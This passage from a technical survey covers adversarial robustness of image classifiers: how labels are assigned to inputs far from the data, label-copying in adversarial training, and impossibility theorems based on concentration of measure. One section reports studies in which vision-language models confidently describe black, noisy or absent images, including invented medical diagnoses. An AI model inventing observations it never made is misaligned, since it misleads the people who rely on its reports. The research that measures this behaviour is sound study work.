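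The comparison uses natural photographs to represent the images people recognise. People also recognise drawings, negatives and the panda with noise added. They still recognise a photograph when faint noise alters it in any of the 3,072 directions, so the set of images they would call a cat also has full dimension. The gap is probably still real, because faint noise has too little variance to change the photographs' participation ratio much, and people would not call static a cat. But nobody has sampled the images people recognise in a way that would allow a fair measurement.

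When Salvatore and colleagues count static that a network calls "cat" as a disagreement with people, they assume that the correct answer is "none of these". If static must belong to one of the ten classes, as a total labelling function requires, the number of such images does not show that any particular answer is wrong. If static instead belongs to Petersen and Zech's nonrelevant class, all of the network's answers are wrong, but none counts as an adversarial error.

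Salvatore and colleagues provide some of the evidence about photographs needed to connect results on noise to adversarial attacks. When they started the search from natural images of other classes, the distance to the manifold was slightly smaller than from noise, and the two distances were strongly correlated across networks. This supports their account better than the dimensions do.

Still, a class can fill a huge region without coming near photographs of another class, so robustness depends on where the regions lie. In the interval example, a classifier that switches at 0, in the middle of the gap, can be confident about nearly every number on the line and still withstand every attack with a budget of 0.5. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's nearest-neighbour rule also gives every input a class and can be right everywhere near the data.

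A correlation across 18 networks does not establish a cause. Adversarial training, which most robust networks undergo, could both make a network robust and shrink its regions. A better test would be to shrink the regions by some other means and check whether robustness increases. Hein and colleagues came close to this in 2018, when they trained a CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence on noise and everything near it. Its average confidence on noise that an attacker had altered fell from 1.00 to 0.11. On attacked photographs it fell from 1.00 to 0.63, and on those of CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, only to 0.86. They didn't measure the regions' dimensions, but the result suggests that reducing confidence on noise helps somewhat with attacked photographs but leaves much of the problem unsolved.

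### Models that can say an image is blank

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in words. They also use a softmax, but to choose each successive piece of text, so they can reply "the image is completely black" instead of naming an object.

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine such models 1,000 questions about photographs, then replaced every photograph with a black image or random noise. They used another language model to judge whether each reply invented content.

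| Model | Invented content, black image | Invented content, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8% | 57.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.6% | 57.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 52.3% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 79.1% |

Accuracy on the original photographs is a poor predictor of these differences, since Molmo2-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 71% and 72% of the questions correctly. Larger models are not necessarily better either. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 invented content for 76% of the black images.

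A linear classifier could tell from the internal activations of all nine models whether the image was black, with at least 99% accuracy. The models that invent content therefore do so even though their activations contain this information, but this does not prove that they use it when producing a reply. Hong and Quan's corrected version classes 48% of the 9,000 cases as refusals. They had earlier concluded that refusal had practically disappeared, but their test had counted explicit refusals as fabrications.

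A black image can also have a correct answer. Of the 1,000 questions, 350 ask whether an object is present, and for a black image the answer is no. The answer to "How many dogs are there?" is zero, but "What colour is the dog?" has no correct answer. Whether an input has a correct label therefore depends on the question. Hong and Quan acknowledge that a model can legitimately answer some of their questions without seeing anything, so their figures may include a few answers that the model did not invent.

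The wording of the prompt also affects the result. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) used black images in a task where a model decides whether a picture supports a statement. The model performed only slightly worse than it did with the real pictures. Given a black image and a statement about a woman sewing her thumb, the model replied to one prompt that the image did not provide enough information, but with another prompt it described a woman in "a red and white plaid shirt".

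Even the leading models of late 2025 often described images they had not been given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them without a picture. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models they tested described visual details over 60% of the time on average, without expressing any doubt. Adding the kind of instructions researchers use in evaluations raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. When they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images, it named a disease far more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Heart attacks and melanoma were among its common answers.

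A missing image and a black one are different tests. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B refused none of the 1,300 questions asked without an image, although it hardly ever invented content for Hong and Quan's black images. A black image may be easier to handle because the model has something to describe. Of the questions without an image, Gemma-4-31B refused 593 of the 600 about consistency and spatial relations but only 21 of the 700 about counting. *OneScene-Bench* counts only explicit refusals, so an answer of "zero" would not count as a refusal.

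Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this behaviour to the training objective. A model learns from questions paired with the images they are about, so its answers to the same questions with blank or unrelated images do not affect the training loss, just as a Bayes classifier's values outside the support do not affect its risk. They then assume that the model answers as if it had seen the kind of image that usually accompanies the question. That would explain the many diseases in Asadi and colleagues' experiment, but the training objective alone does not imply it.

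In a test by Ahmed and colleagues, ten models invented answers for between 45% and 88% of the blank or mismatched images. These rates are probably too high, because people confirmed only about 60% of the inventions that the automatic judge flagged. When the team trained one of the models further on matching images alone, its rate of invented answers on blank images rose from 72% to 100%, although its accuracy on real images improved.

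Adding blank images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct answer, reduced the rate on blank images to zero. On mismatched images the rate was still 92%, compared with about 31% before any further training. The model had learned to refuse when shown a black frame, but it did not extend that refusal to other images unrelated to the question.

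## Rules for extending labels beyond the data

Researchers who want a classifier to be right about altered photographs need labels that nobody has collected, so they generate them by rule. The most common rule copies the original image's label to every altered version within the perturbation budget. Other rules use the class of the nearest labelled data or a prediction of what a person would call the input.

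### Copying the label to the whole ball

Adversarial training, the standard way to make a network robust, copies the label of each training image to nearby inputs. For each image x with label y, it searches the ball of radius r around x for the image x′ on which the network does worst, then trains the network to output y there. This rule assigns the class y to every input in the ball. Corrupted-instance risk is based on the same loss. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) point out in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* that a loss that depends only on the classifier, x and y cannot account for the correct class of x′.

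Copying gives some inputs conflicting labels when balls of different classes overlap. In the interval example, the inputs −1 and 1 are 2 apart, so an attacker with a budget of 1.2 can move either of them to 0. The rule then labels 0 as both classes, and every classifier fails on at least one of the two inputs.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a distribution r-separated if inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that for any r-separated distribution, some classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 0 at budget r. Their classifier returns the class nearest to the input. An input x of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. Moving x by at most r to a point x′ changes each distance by at most r, so x′ is within r of class y and at least r from every other class.

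The proof does not rule out ties, where an input is exactly r from more than one class, and these can change the lowest possible risk. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, consider three equally likely classes, each a single point in the plane: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the changes in the two coordinates, so every pair is exactly 2 apart, and the balls of radius r = 1 around the points all contain the origin. An attacker who moves every point there forces the classifier to guess, so the lowest possible risk is 2/3. If the third point shifts left by any amount, its ball no longer touches the others, and the lowest risk drops to 1/3. The theorem therefore needs classes that are strictly more than 2r apart.

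Real images easily meet this condition. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest infinity-norm distance between training images of different classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The balls stay apart for budgets up to half that distance.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
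| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

They set aside a handful of images from the last two datasets, mainly very noisy ones and duplicates with conflicting labels. The distances were also measured on samples, and adding more images can shrink them but never increase them. Classes are less cleanly separated in other kinds of data. Of the 13 datasets in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021), five contain examples with nearly identical features but different labels, mostly datasets whose features had been reduced to yes-or-no values.

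Separation guarantees that copied labels do not contradict one another, but they can still be wrong. On CIFAR-10, training images of different classes are at least 54 grey levels apart. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) attacked 10,000 test images with the standard budget of only 8 grey levels and collected the 2,629 that its best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified these images. For 727 of them, at most one of the four recovered the original label, and no person did so with high confidence. The exact number means little with so few raters, most of them from the research team, but it suggests that copying mislabels some images even at this budget.

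### Copied labels as label noise

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that copying an image's label to its attacked version does harm well before the image changes class. They assume that every input has a true probability for each class. An attack shifts these probabilities, but the copied label still reflects the old ones. They measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of classes. Up to sampling error, the share of wrong labels in the attacked training set is at least the average shift.

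For an attacker who knows the true probabilities, they derive a lower bound on that share:

(r/2)(1 − q)(σ_m/L) − (r²/4)σ_M − a term for sampling error

Here q is the average true probability of the labels in the original data, L limits how fast a label's probability can change between nearby images, and σ_m and σ_M are lower and upper limits on that probability's curvature. For small budgets r, the bound grows with r and with the ambiguity of the data, 1 − q. At larger budgets, the r² term makes it decrease. If the class of every original image is certain, q is 1 and the bound is never positive, so it proves nothing about such images.

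In Dong and colleagues' example, an attack lowers the true probability of the original class from 1 to 1 − η on every image. With η = 0.1, they count at least 10% of the copied labels as wrong, because labels drawn from the true probabilities would differ that often. But the original class is still the most probable class for every one of these images. The argument also depends on true probabilities at x′, which the data do not determine if x′ is off-support. It therefore shows that copying is noisy relative to a labelling function already assumed to cover every input.

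The experiments do not depend on that assumption. In adversarial training, a network's error on attacked test images often starts to rise again after a certain point, an effect called robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, with a budget of 16 grey levels, then used standard training on the resulting fixed images. The network overfitted markedly, but networks trained on images with Gaussian noise did not, even at a radius of 80. Altering pixels is therefore not enough on its own to cause overfitting, which is consistent with the idea that the attack makes the labels less accurate.

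*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) offers another explanation, that networks overfit because they memorise examples too hard for them to learn robustly. Randomly shuffling the labels of those examples barely changed the course of accuracy on attacked test images. This could mean that correct labels don't matter for these examples, or that attacks had already made the copied labels about as useless as random ones. The test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

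Many researchers soften the copied label, for example by mixing it with another network's predictions. This helps, but according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), there is still no unified explanation of why.

### Labelling by the nearest class

The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof gives every input the class of the nearest data, so it also works as a labelling rule. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Sadia Chowdhury and Ruth Urner use this rule to choose one Bayes classifier among the many that fit the data equally well. Their *margin-canonical* Bayes classifier gives the most probable class on the support. Off the support, it gives the class whose region is closer, breaking ties arbitrarily. Given the two class regions and a distance, the rule labels every input. For the interval data, it puts the boundary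 at 0.

The *margin rate* Φ(r) is this classifier's prediction-change risk at budget r. For the intervals, Φ(r) is 0 up to r = 1 and then equals r − 1 until it reaches 1 at r = 2.

Chowdhury and Urner prove that accuracy and robustness nearly coincide if Φ(r) is at most ε. The margin-canonical classifier's corrupted-instance risk is then within ε of the lowest possible, and any classifier with the lowest corrupted-instance risk has an ordinary error within ε of the lowest possible. This follows because a classifier's corrupted-instance risk is never below its ordinary error, and the margin-canonical classifier's corrupted-instance risk is at most ε above the lowest possible ordinary error. The most robust classifier's corrupted-instance risk is no higher, so its ordinary error is also within ε of the minimum. At r = 1.1 on the intervals, for example, the most robust classifier has an ordinary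 error of at most 0.1.

If the labels are also deterministic, so that each input in the support has only one possible class, the two classifiers disagree on at most ε of the data. Otherwise, they can disagree on much more. Suppose the data fill two rectangles side by side, and class 1 has a probability of 51% in the upper half of each and 49% in the lower half. The most accurate classifier separates upper from lower, with an error of 0.49. A classifier that is constant on each rectangle disagrees with it on half the data and has an error of 0.50, but it has no boundary inside the data, so it is more robust even at a fairly small budget.

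Chowdhury and Urner also warn that a slightly excessive budget can have the same effect when labels are deterministic. For example, if two equally likely points, one of each class, are a distance of 1 apart, the margin-canonical classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 0 up to r = 0.5. At r = 0.51, an attacker can push either point across the midpoint, and the risk jumps to 1. A constant function has a risk of 1/2, which is now the lowest possible because the balls around the two points overlap. But it mislabels one of the points, so it disagrees with the most accurate classifier on half the probability mass.

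They infer that any learning method that converges to the best value of one loss fails on the other. This claim is too strong at r = 0.51, where a classifier with its boundary 0.9 from one point and 0.1 from the other makes no errors and also has a risk of 1/2. The conflict becomes unavoidable when r exceeds 1, because each ball then contains the other point and every accurate classifier has a risk of 1.

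Adversarial training has an implicit rule for filling gaps. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) describe an earlier result showing that the optimal robust classifiers converge to a Bayes classifier with the shortest possible boundary as r shrinks to 0. On a line, every threshold in the gap gives a boundary of one point, so this rule does not determine which threshold to use. Their new theorem assumes a positive density everywhere, which leaves no gap to fill. Under that assumption, the robust boundary stays within a constant times √r of the Bayes boundary, or within a constant times r if the Bayes boundary is smooth enough.

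### Robustness that adapts to the data

Even a budget small enough to avoid collisions can be a poor standard, because the closest pair of examples from different classes limits it across the whole space. Chowdhury and Urner give an example with four points: (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) in one class, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) in the other. The pair on the left is 0.2 apart, which limits the budget r to 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal for that budget, but it is only 0.1 from (1, 0.9), although the nearest point of the other class on the right is 1.1 away.

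This is why the *adaptive robust loss* lets the perturbation budget vary with x. To pass at x, a classifier must label x correctly and give the same label throughout the largest ball around x on which the margin-canonical classifier's label is constant.

In the interval example, the classifier that switches at 0.8 has an adaptive robust loss of 0.5. For an input x between 1 and 2, the margin-canonical answer stays the same down to 0, but this classifier's answer changes at 0.8, so every input on the right fails. Every input on the left passes, because the classifier's answer stays the same past 0, where it is allowed to change. With a fixed budget of 0.5, the corrupted-instance risk was only 0.15.

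The loss does not depend on how far the boundary is from 0. A classifier that switches at 0.01 also has a loss of 0.5, because each input on the right is slightly closer to the boundary than the required radius. So a tiny disagreement in the middle of an empty gap counts as much as a large one next to the data.

Chowdhury and Urner also propose a substitute that needs only a sample. Each training example gets a ball whose radius is a fraction c of its distance to the nearest example with a different label. If c is at most 1/2, balls of different classes do not overlap. With c = 1/2 and unlimited data from the intervals, the ball around a point x in the right interval reaches down to (x − 1)/2. The classifier that switches at 0.01 then fails only for x below 1.02, so its loss is 0.01. This is much lower than its loss under the original definition, and more data would not remove the difference.

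The balls can also provide extra training data. The method draws random points from each ball, gives them the label of the example at the centre, and classifies new inputs by the nearest point in the enlarged set. Chowdhury and Urner prove that, with deterministic labels and c = 1/2, its ordinary error becomes as small as one likes with enough data. The proof does not show that the learned boundary approaches the margin-canonical one. The required sample size also contains the factor (3√d/ρ)ᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions and ρ is the largest budget at which the margin rate stays within the allowed error. With d = 3,072 and ρ = 1, that factor is about 10⁶⁸⁰⁰. The method did well in small experiments, cutting a network's error from 10.4% to 3.8% on one synthetic dataset of wavy lines.

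Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, independently arrived at almost the same labelling rule. The main difference is that their standard of robustness uses a region V_x instead of a ball, where V_x contains all inputs closer to x than to any data of the other class. For x = 1.5 in the interval example, Chowdhury and Urner's ball runs from 0 to 3, while V_x runs from 0.25 to infinity.

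Their *neighbourhood-preserving* Bayes classifier is as accurate under attack within these regions as the ordinary Bayes classifier is without attack. They also prove that no classifier can keep that accuracy on regions that are strictly larger everywhere. One can still enlarge some regions by shrinking others, so the classifier is only a local optimum.

The neighbourhood-preserving classifier is harder to learn than an accurate one. One learning rule takes a majority vote among the k training examples nearest to an input. For ordinary accuracy, k must grow without limit as the sample size n grows, while k/n goes to 0. To approach the neighbourhood-preserving classifier, k must also grow faster than log n. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that slower growth fails on a simple distribution, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1 and class 1 having probability x at input x. A classifier can be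 accurate overall even if the less likely class wins the vote by chance in a few small regions, but an attacker will look for those regions.

With a finite sample, the nearest example can also belong to the wrong class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image may be far from every other class and even farther from the known examples of its own. Separation does not prevent this, because it sets a minimum distance between classes but does not limit how spread out each class is.

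### Labels that follow human perception

The rules so far measure distance in the input space, which is not how people judge images. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) show that an attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16 grey levels can make a frog look partly like a deer, while copying the original label still trains the network to answer "frog". Doubling the training budget from 8 to 16 reduced one standard method's accuracy on unaltered images from 81% to 65%, although it made the network more robust to attacks at 16. For another method, TRADES, even robustness at 16 fell, from 19% to 10%.

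Under one rule, the correct label of an image is the one a person is likely to give it. Images in the ball around x are *oracle-invariant* if they have the same label as x, and the network should give them that label too. They are *oracle-sensitive* if they have a different label, which the network should give them instead. For images that no one can label, there is "no specification", so the labelling function in effect has gaps.

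Nobody can ask people about millions of altered images during training, so *oracle-aligned adversarial training* has to guess what they would say. Once the budget has grown to three-quarters of its maximum, the method alternates between two kinds of image:

- To produce oracle-invariant images, the attacker pays a penalty for changes that people would notice. A learned measure of visual similarity called LPIPS estimates how noticeable they are. The network should then answer as it does on x.
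- For oracle-sensitive images, the attacker pays no such penalty. The target is a weighted average of the network's predictions on x and on a version of x attacked with an equal or larger budget.

Suppose the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.3 on the strongly attacked one. If the original has a weight of 0.8, the target for "frog" is 0.78. A lower probability on the attacked image would lower the target, even if the image still looked like a frog to a person.

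The resulting networks were more robust than earlier ones at a budget of 16 and at the usual budget of 8. But the method is circular as a source of labels, because it uses the network's own prediction in place of a person's. Addepalli and colleagues justify this by observing that strong attacks on robust networks produce images that people also see as the new class.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) casts doubt on using robust networks as substitutes for people. The study tested four robust ImageNet networks, using an image generator to search for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two networks' answers for a total of 1,008 pictures. On the pictures generated to make it disagree with another network, each network matched a participant's choice about half the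 time, whereas the majority answer of the other participants matched that choice about 86% of the time.

The four networks' average agreement with people had to be about 50%, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers and each human choice agreed with exactly one of them. The result shows only that none of the four matched people's choices better than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose the pictures, which are not slightly altered photographs, to be divisive, so the gap may be smaller inside the balls that Addepalli and colleagues use. Still, the gap gives little reason to trust a network to decide where a frog becomes a deer.

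Some researchers give less weight to images far from the data instead of finding labels for them. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) treats attacks whose features drift far from their class as contributing little to robustness, partly because such regions have negligible probability under the data distribution. This reason is weak because an attacker does not draw inputs from that distribution. A better reason would be that such images no longer show the class, but researchers would have to check this with people.

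### A class for a blank frame

The nearest-class rule labels a blank frame solely by its distance from the images in each class. In the 2-norm, the squared distance from a CIFAR image to a uniform frame of grey level g is 3,072 × [(m − g)² + v], where m is the average of the image's values and v is their variance. The frame therefore gets the label of whichever class contains the lowest-contrast image whose average brightness is close to g.

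The grey frame's label can also change with the norm. Suppose one image shows an airplane as four white pixels in a sky of grey level 128, and another shows a ship in fog, with every value 20 levels away from 128. In the 2-norm, the frame is about 440 from the airplane and 1,109 from the ship, so it is labelled an airplane. In the infinity-norm, the distances are 127 and 20, so it is labelled a ship, though nothing in the frame itself is a reason to prefer either label.

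One can defend these labels as a harmless convention. Kim and Kwon note that in their three-point example, a classifier can give any answer outside all the balls without affecting the risk. With an infinity-norm budget r, an attacker can turn an image into a uniform grey frame only if all of the image's values lie within 2r of one another. At a budget of 8 grey levels, only images that are already almost blank meet this condition. The class that the rule gives the frame therefore does not affect the risk on ordinary photographs.

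The defence works as long as the budget is less than half the distance between the classes, or about 27 grey levels for the CIFAR-10 training images. Within that limit, an altered image is still closer to its own class than to any other, so the nearest-class rule gives the same labels as copying the original label. At larger budgets, the convention affects the results. On the intervals with r = 1.2, the classifier that switches at 0 has a corrupted-instance risk of 0.2, but an error-region risk of 0 if nearest-class labels count as correct. At a budget of 128, every photograph can become the grey frame, so the class invented for that frame helps determine the risk of every classifier.

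The defence does not apply to adaptive robustness, which has no budget to keep attacks out of the empty regions. The labelling convention therefore determines where the boundary should be, and it makes a classifier that switches at 0.01 fail on half the data. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's regions require every number above 1.5 to get the same label as 1.5, however far it is from the data.

The rule still has problems when budgets are small, because the labels it assigns inside the balls matter. After an attack of 8 grey levels, a CIFAR-10 training image is still at least 46 levels from every training image of another class, so the rule gives it its original class. But Bartoldson and colleagues' raters could not reliably identify the original class of 727 test images attacked with the same budget. For 39% of those images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network.

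## Impossibility theorems and the labels they assume

For some data distributions, theorists have proved that small perturbations defeat every classifier that makes a few mistakes. Most of the proofs use concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. The proofs compare the classifier's answer at the perturbed input x′ with different things, so they differ in how much of the result still holds if inputs outside the distribution's support have no correct class.

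### Concentration of measure

A string of 10,000 random bits contains about 5,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 50. About half of all strings have 5,000 ones or fewer. Flipping at most 100 bits can turn any string with up to 5,100 ones into one of these, and about 98% of strings have that few. By comparison, two random strings differ in about 5,000 bits.

In a concentrated space, almost all the probability lies close to any set that is not too small. The concentration function α(b) measures this. It is the largest probability, over all sets with probability at least 1/2, that a random input lies farther than b from the set. For the 10,000-bit strings, α(100) is about 0.02.

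### A 1% error region on the Boolean cube

The Boolean cube is the set of all n-bit strings. Diochnos and colleagues assume that the data are uniformly distributed on it and that the attacker can flip only a limited number of bits. Suppose n is 10,000 and the classifier h has an error of 1%.

1. Let E be the error region, the set of all strings x with h(x) ≠ c(x). It contains 1% of the cube.
2. An isoperimetric inequality gives the shape that is hardest for the attacker to reach. Among all sets of a given size, a ball of strings around a single string grows the least when one adds everything within r flips of the set.
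3. Around the string of all zeros, a ball with 1% of the cube contains the strings with at most about 4,884 ones, since 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean.
4. Each flip adds one to that limit. After 117 flips it passes 5,000, so at least half of all strings are within reach of an error. After 234 flips, 99% are.

For large n, these numbers are about 1.17√n and 2.34√n. Diochnos and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker bound that holds for every n, 1.52√n for reaching 50%. Other error regions are usually much easier to reach. For example, if a classifier is wrong exactly when the first seven bits are all 1, its error is 0.8%, and seven flips are enough to reach an error from any string.

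Only step 1 uses the labelling function, but it requires the function to be defined on every string. On the uniform cube this adds no further assumption, because every string is in the support.

However, a string can be in the support without being meaningful. If the bits are the pixels of a 100-by-100 black-and-white image, the uniform distribution sets each pixel by a coin toss, and practically every image it produces is static. Suppose static belongs to Petersen and Zech's nonrelevant class, and only one image in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ shows anything. Even if the classifier were wrong about every image that shows something, E would have probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, and the bound that holds for every n would rise from 152 flips to about 4,160. The theorem is still true, but an attacker who changes 4,160 of 10,000 pixels has nearly replaced the image.

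### Theorems that need labels only on the support

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used data from two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. An input's class is the sphere it lies on. They counted errors only on the inner sphere, so the space between the spheres needs no labels. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point there to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function. With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, this bound is about 0.10.

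They also trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but an attack that kept every point on its own sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. For an error rate of one in 10 million, the theorem allows an average distance of at most about 0.23, so the network was not far from the best possible.

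Under the theorem, a model can avoid adversarial examples only by making no errors at all. A simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data. With a million training points, it again classified every random test point correctly but had adversarial examples.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to any concentrated distribution, without using an isoperimetric inequality. Suppose that the error set E has probability greater than α(b), but that at most half of the data lie within b of it. Then the set S of inputs farther than b from E has probability at least 1/2. By the definition of α, the inputs farther than b from S have probability at most α(b). E has a higher probability than that, so some point of E lies within b of S,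 which contradicts the definition of S. More than half of the data must therefore lie within b of an error, and a further budget b₂ extends this to all but α(b₂) of the data.

Removing every off-support input from E does not change E's probability, so the proof still holds if only inputs in the support have labels. Labels on a thin shell around the support can only add errors for the attacker to find. E also does not have to be an error region, since the theorem holds for any undesired event.

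Mahloujifar and colleagues list many concentrated spaces, including spheres, Gaussian distributions and all distributions with independent coordinates, but leave open whether photographs are concentrated. When the coordinates are independent, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find the perturbations in polynomial time.

There is reason to think they are not, at least when all the classes are taken together. In the interval example, the left interval has half the probability, and expanding it by 0.5 does not reach the right one. So α(0.5) is 1/2, and the theorem covers only classifiers that are wrong more than half the time. The same happens whenever a gap wider than the budget separates one half of the data from the other. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 54 grey levels apart. If that holds for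 the whole distribution, any five classes together have half the probability, and an attacker with an infinity-norm budget below 54 grey levels cannot reach them from the other five.

Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, avoids this problem by assuming concentration within each class separately. The assumption is a transport inequality with a constant σ, which Dohmatob calls the natural noise level of the class. A Gaussian class with standard deviation σ in every direction satisfies it. If the classifier's error on the class is e, the theorem limits its accuracy under attack once the budget exceeds σ√(2 ln(1/e)), and this limit falls as the budget grows. For an error of 1%, the threshold is about 3σ, and at a budget of 5σ the classifier's accuracy on the class is at most about 14%. For comparison, two random images from such a Gaussian class with 3,072 coordinates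 are about 78σ apart.

Dohmatob compares the classifier's answer at x′ with the class of x. In one version of the theorem, the attacker can move only within the support of that class. If the classes do not overlap, x′ still belongs to the class of x, so a different answer there is an error. Another version lets the attacker move anywhere in the input space, where x′ might have another class or none.

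For photographs, σ may be too large for the theorem to matter. σ cannot be smaller than the standard deviation of the class in any direction, and photographs vary a lot in overall brightness. If the average brightness of a class has a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, then σ is at least 5.5 for CIFAR images. A budget of 5σ is then at least about 28, which is more than the typical distance between two images of pure static, about 23.

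### Theorems about changed answers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generative model g produces the images. It takes a code z of d independent Gaussian numbers and turns it into an image g(z). If moving the code by a distance t never moves the image by more than Lt, and no answer covers more than half of the data, then

Pr[ some image within η gets a different answer ] ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

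At η = 2L, the right-hand side is 0.83. If the data are rescaled so that images and codes have the same average norm, that norm is at least √(d − 1), so a perturbation of size 2L is small by comparison when d is large and L is not.

The perturbed images all come from g, so they lie in the support. But the theorem guarantees only that the answer changes. It uses no labels, so it applies to the labelling function too. If no class covers more than half of the data, then at least 83% of images lie within 2L of an image whose correct class is different, and even a perfect classifier must change its answer within that distance. Fawzi and colleagues accept that either small perturbations can also fool people, or no smooth model with a high-dimensional code describes natural images.

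They also show that letting an attacker leave the support at most halves the achievable robustness. Any classifier f can be modified to give each off-support input the label that f gives the nearest image from g. If a perturbation of size δ changes the modified classifier's answer, the image nearest the perturbed input is at most 2δ from the original, and f labels the two differently. So if f withstands perturbations of size s within the support, the modified classifier withstands all perturbations smaller than s/2. Leaving the support may do far more damage to a network that has not been modified this way.

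Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, let x′ lie anywhere in the unit cube, the set of inputs whose coordinates are all between 0 and 1. They measure how spread out a class is by its maximum density U, which is 1 for a uniform distribution and larger for any other. If the classifier assigns the class to at most half of the cube, the share of its inputs that the classifier gets wrong, or that an attacker can move to a different answer within a 2-norm budget r, is at least

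1 − U · exp(−πr²)/(2πr).

(Their formula has 2π in the exponent, but the lemma they derive it from gives π.) With U = 1 and r = 1, the share is over 99% in any dimension.

Their definition, like corrupted-instance risk, compares the classifier's answer at x′ with the class of x. Even the true function can therefore fail, as it did for parity. For example, if the data are uniform and the correct class depends only on whether the first coordinate is above 1/2, changing that coordinate by slightly more than 1/2 is always enough to change the class.

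*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also derives limits for classifiers with no ordinary error, using optimal transport, the theory of matching one distribution with another to minimize a quantity such as total distance. In the interval example with a budget of 1.2, one can pair each class 0 input between −1.4 and −1 with the class 1 input 2.4 to its right. An attacker can move both members of a pair to their midpoint, where the classifier must fail on one of them whether or not the midpoint has a correct class. These pairs include 40% of each class, so the corrupted-instance risk is at least 0.2.

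*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds a similar limit that more data would not remove. Its bounds contain a statistical term and an adversarial term, and in the worst case the adversarial term remains even if the learner knows the distribution.

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | What the attack achieves | If only the support has labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diochnos and colleagues | Uniform bit strings | A wrong answer at x′ | Unchanged |
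| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on spheres | A wrong answer at x′ | Unchanged |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | A wrong answer at x′ | Unchanged |
| Dohmatob | Concentration within each class | An answer other than the class of x | A wrong answer if x′ stays in the support of its class |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of Gaussian codes | A changed answer | Unchanged, since it uses no labels |
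| Shafahi and colleagues | Limited density in each class | An answer other than the class of x | No proof of an error when x′ is off-support |

In the last row, the errors would return if a shell around the support were at least as thick as the attacker's budget and every input in that shell had the class of the original image.

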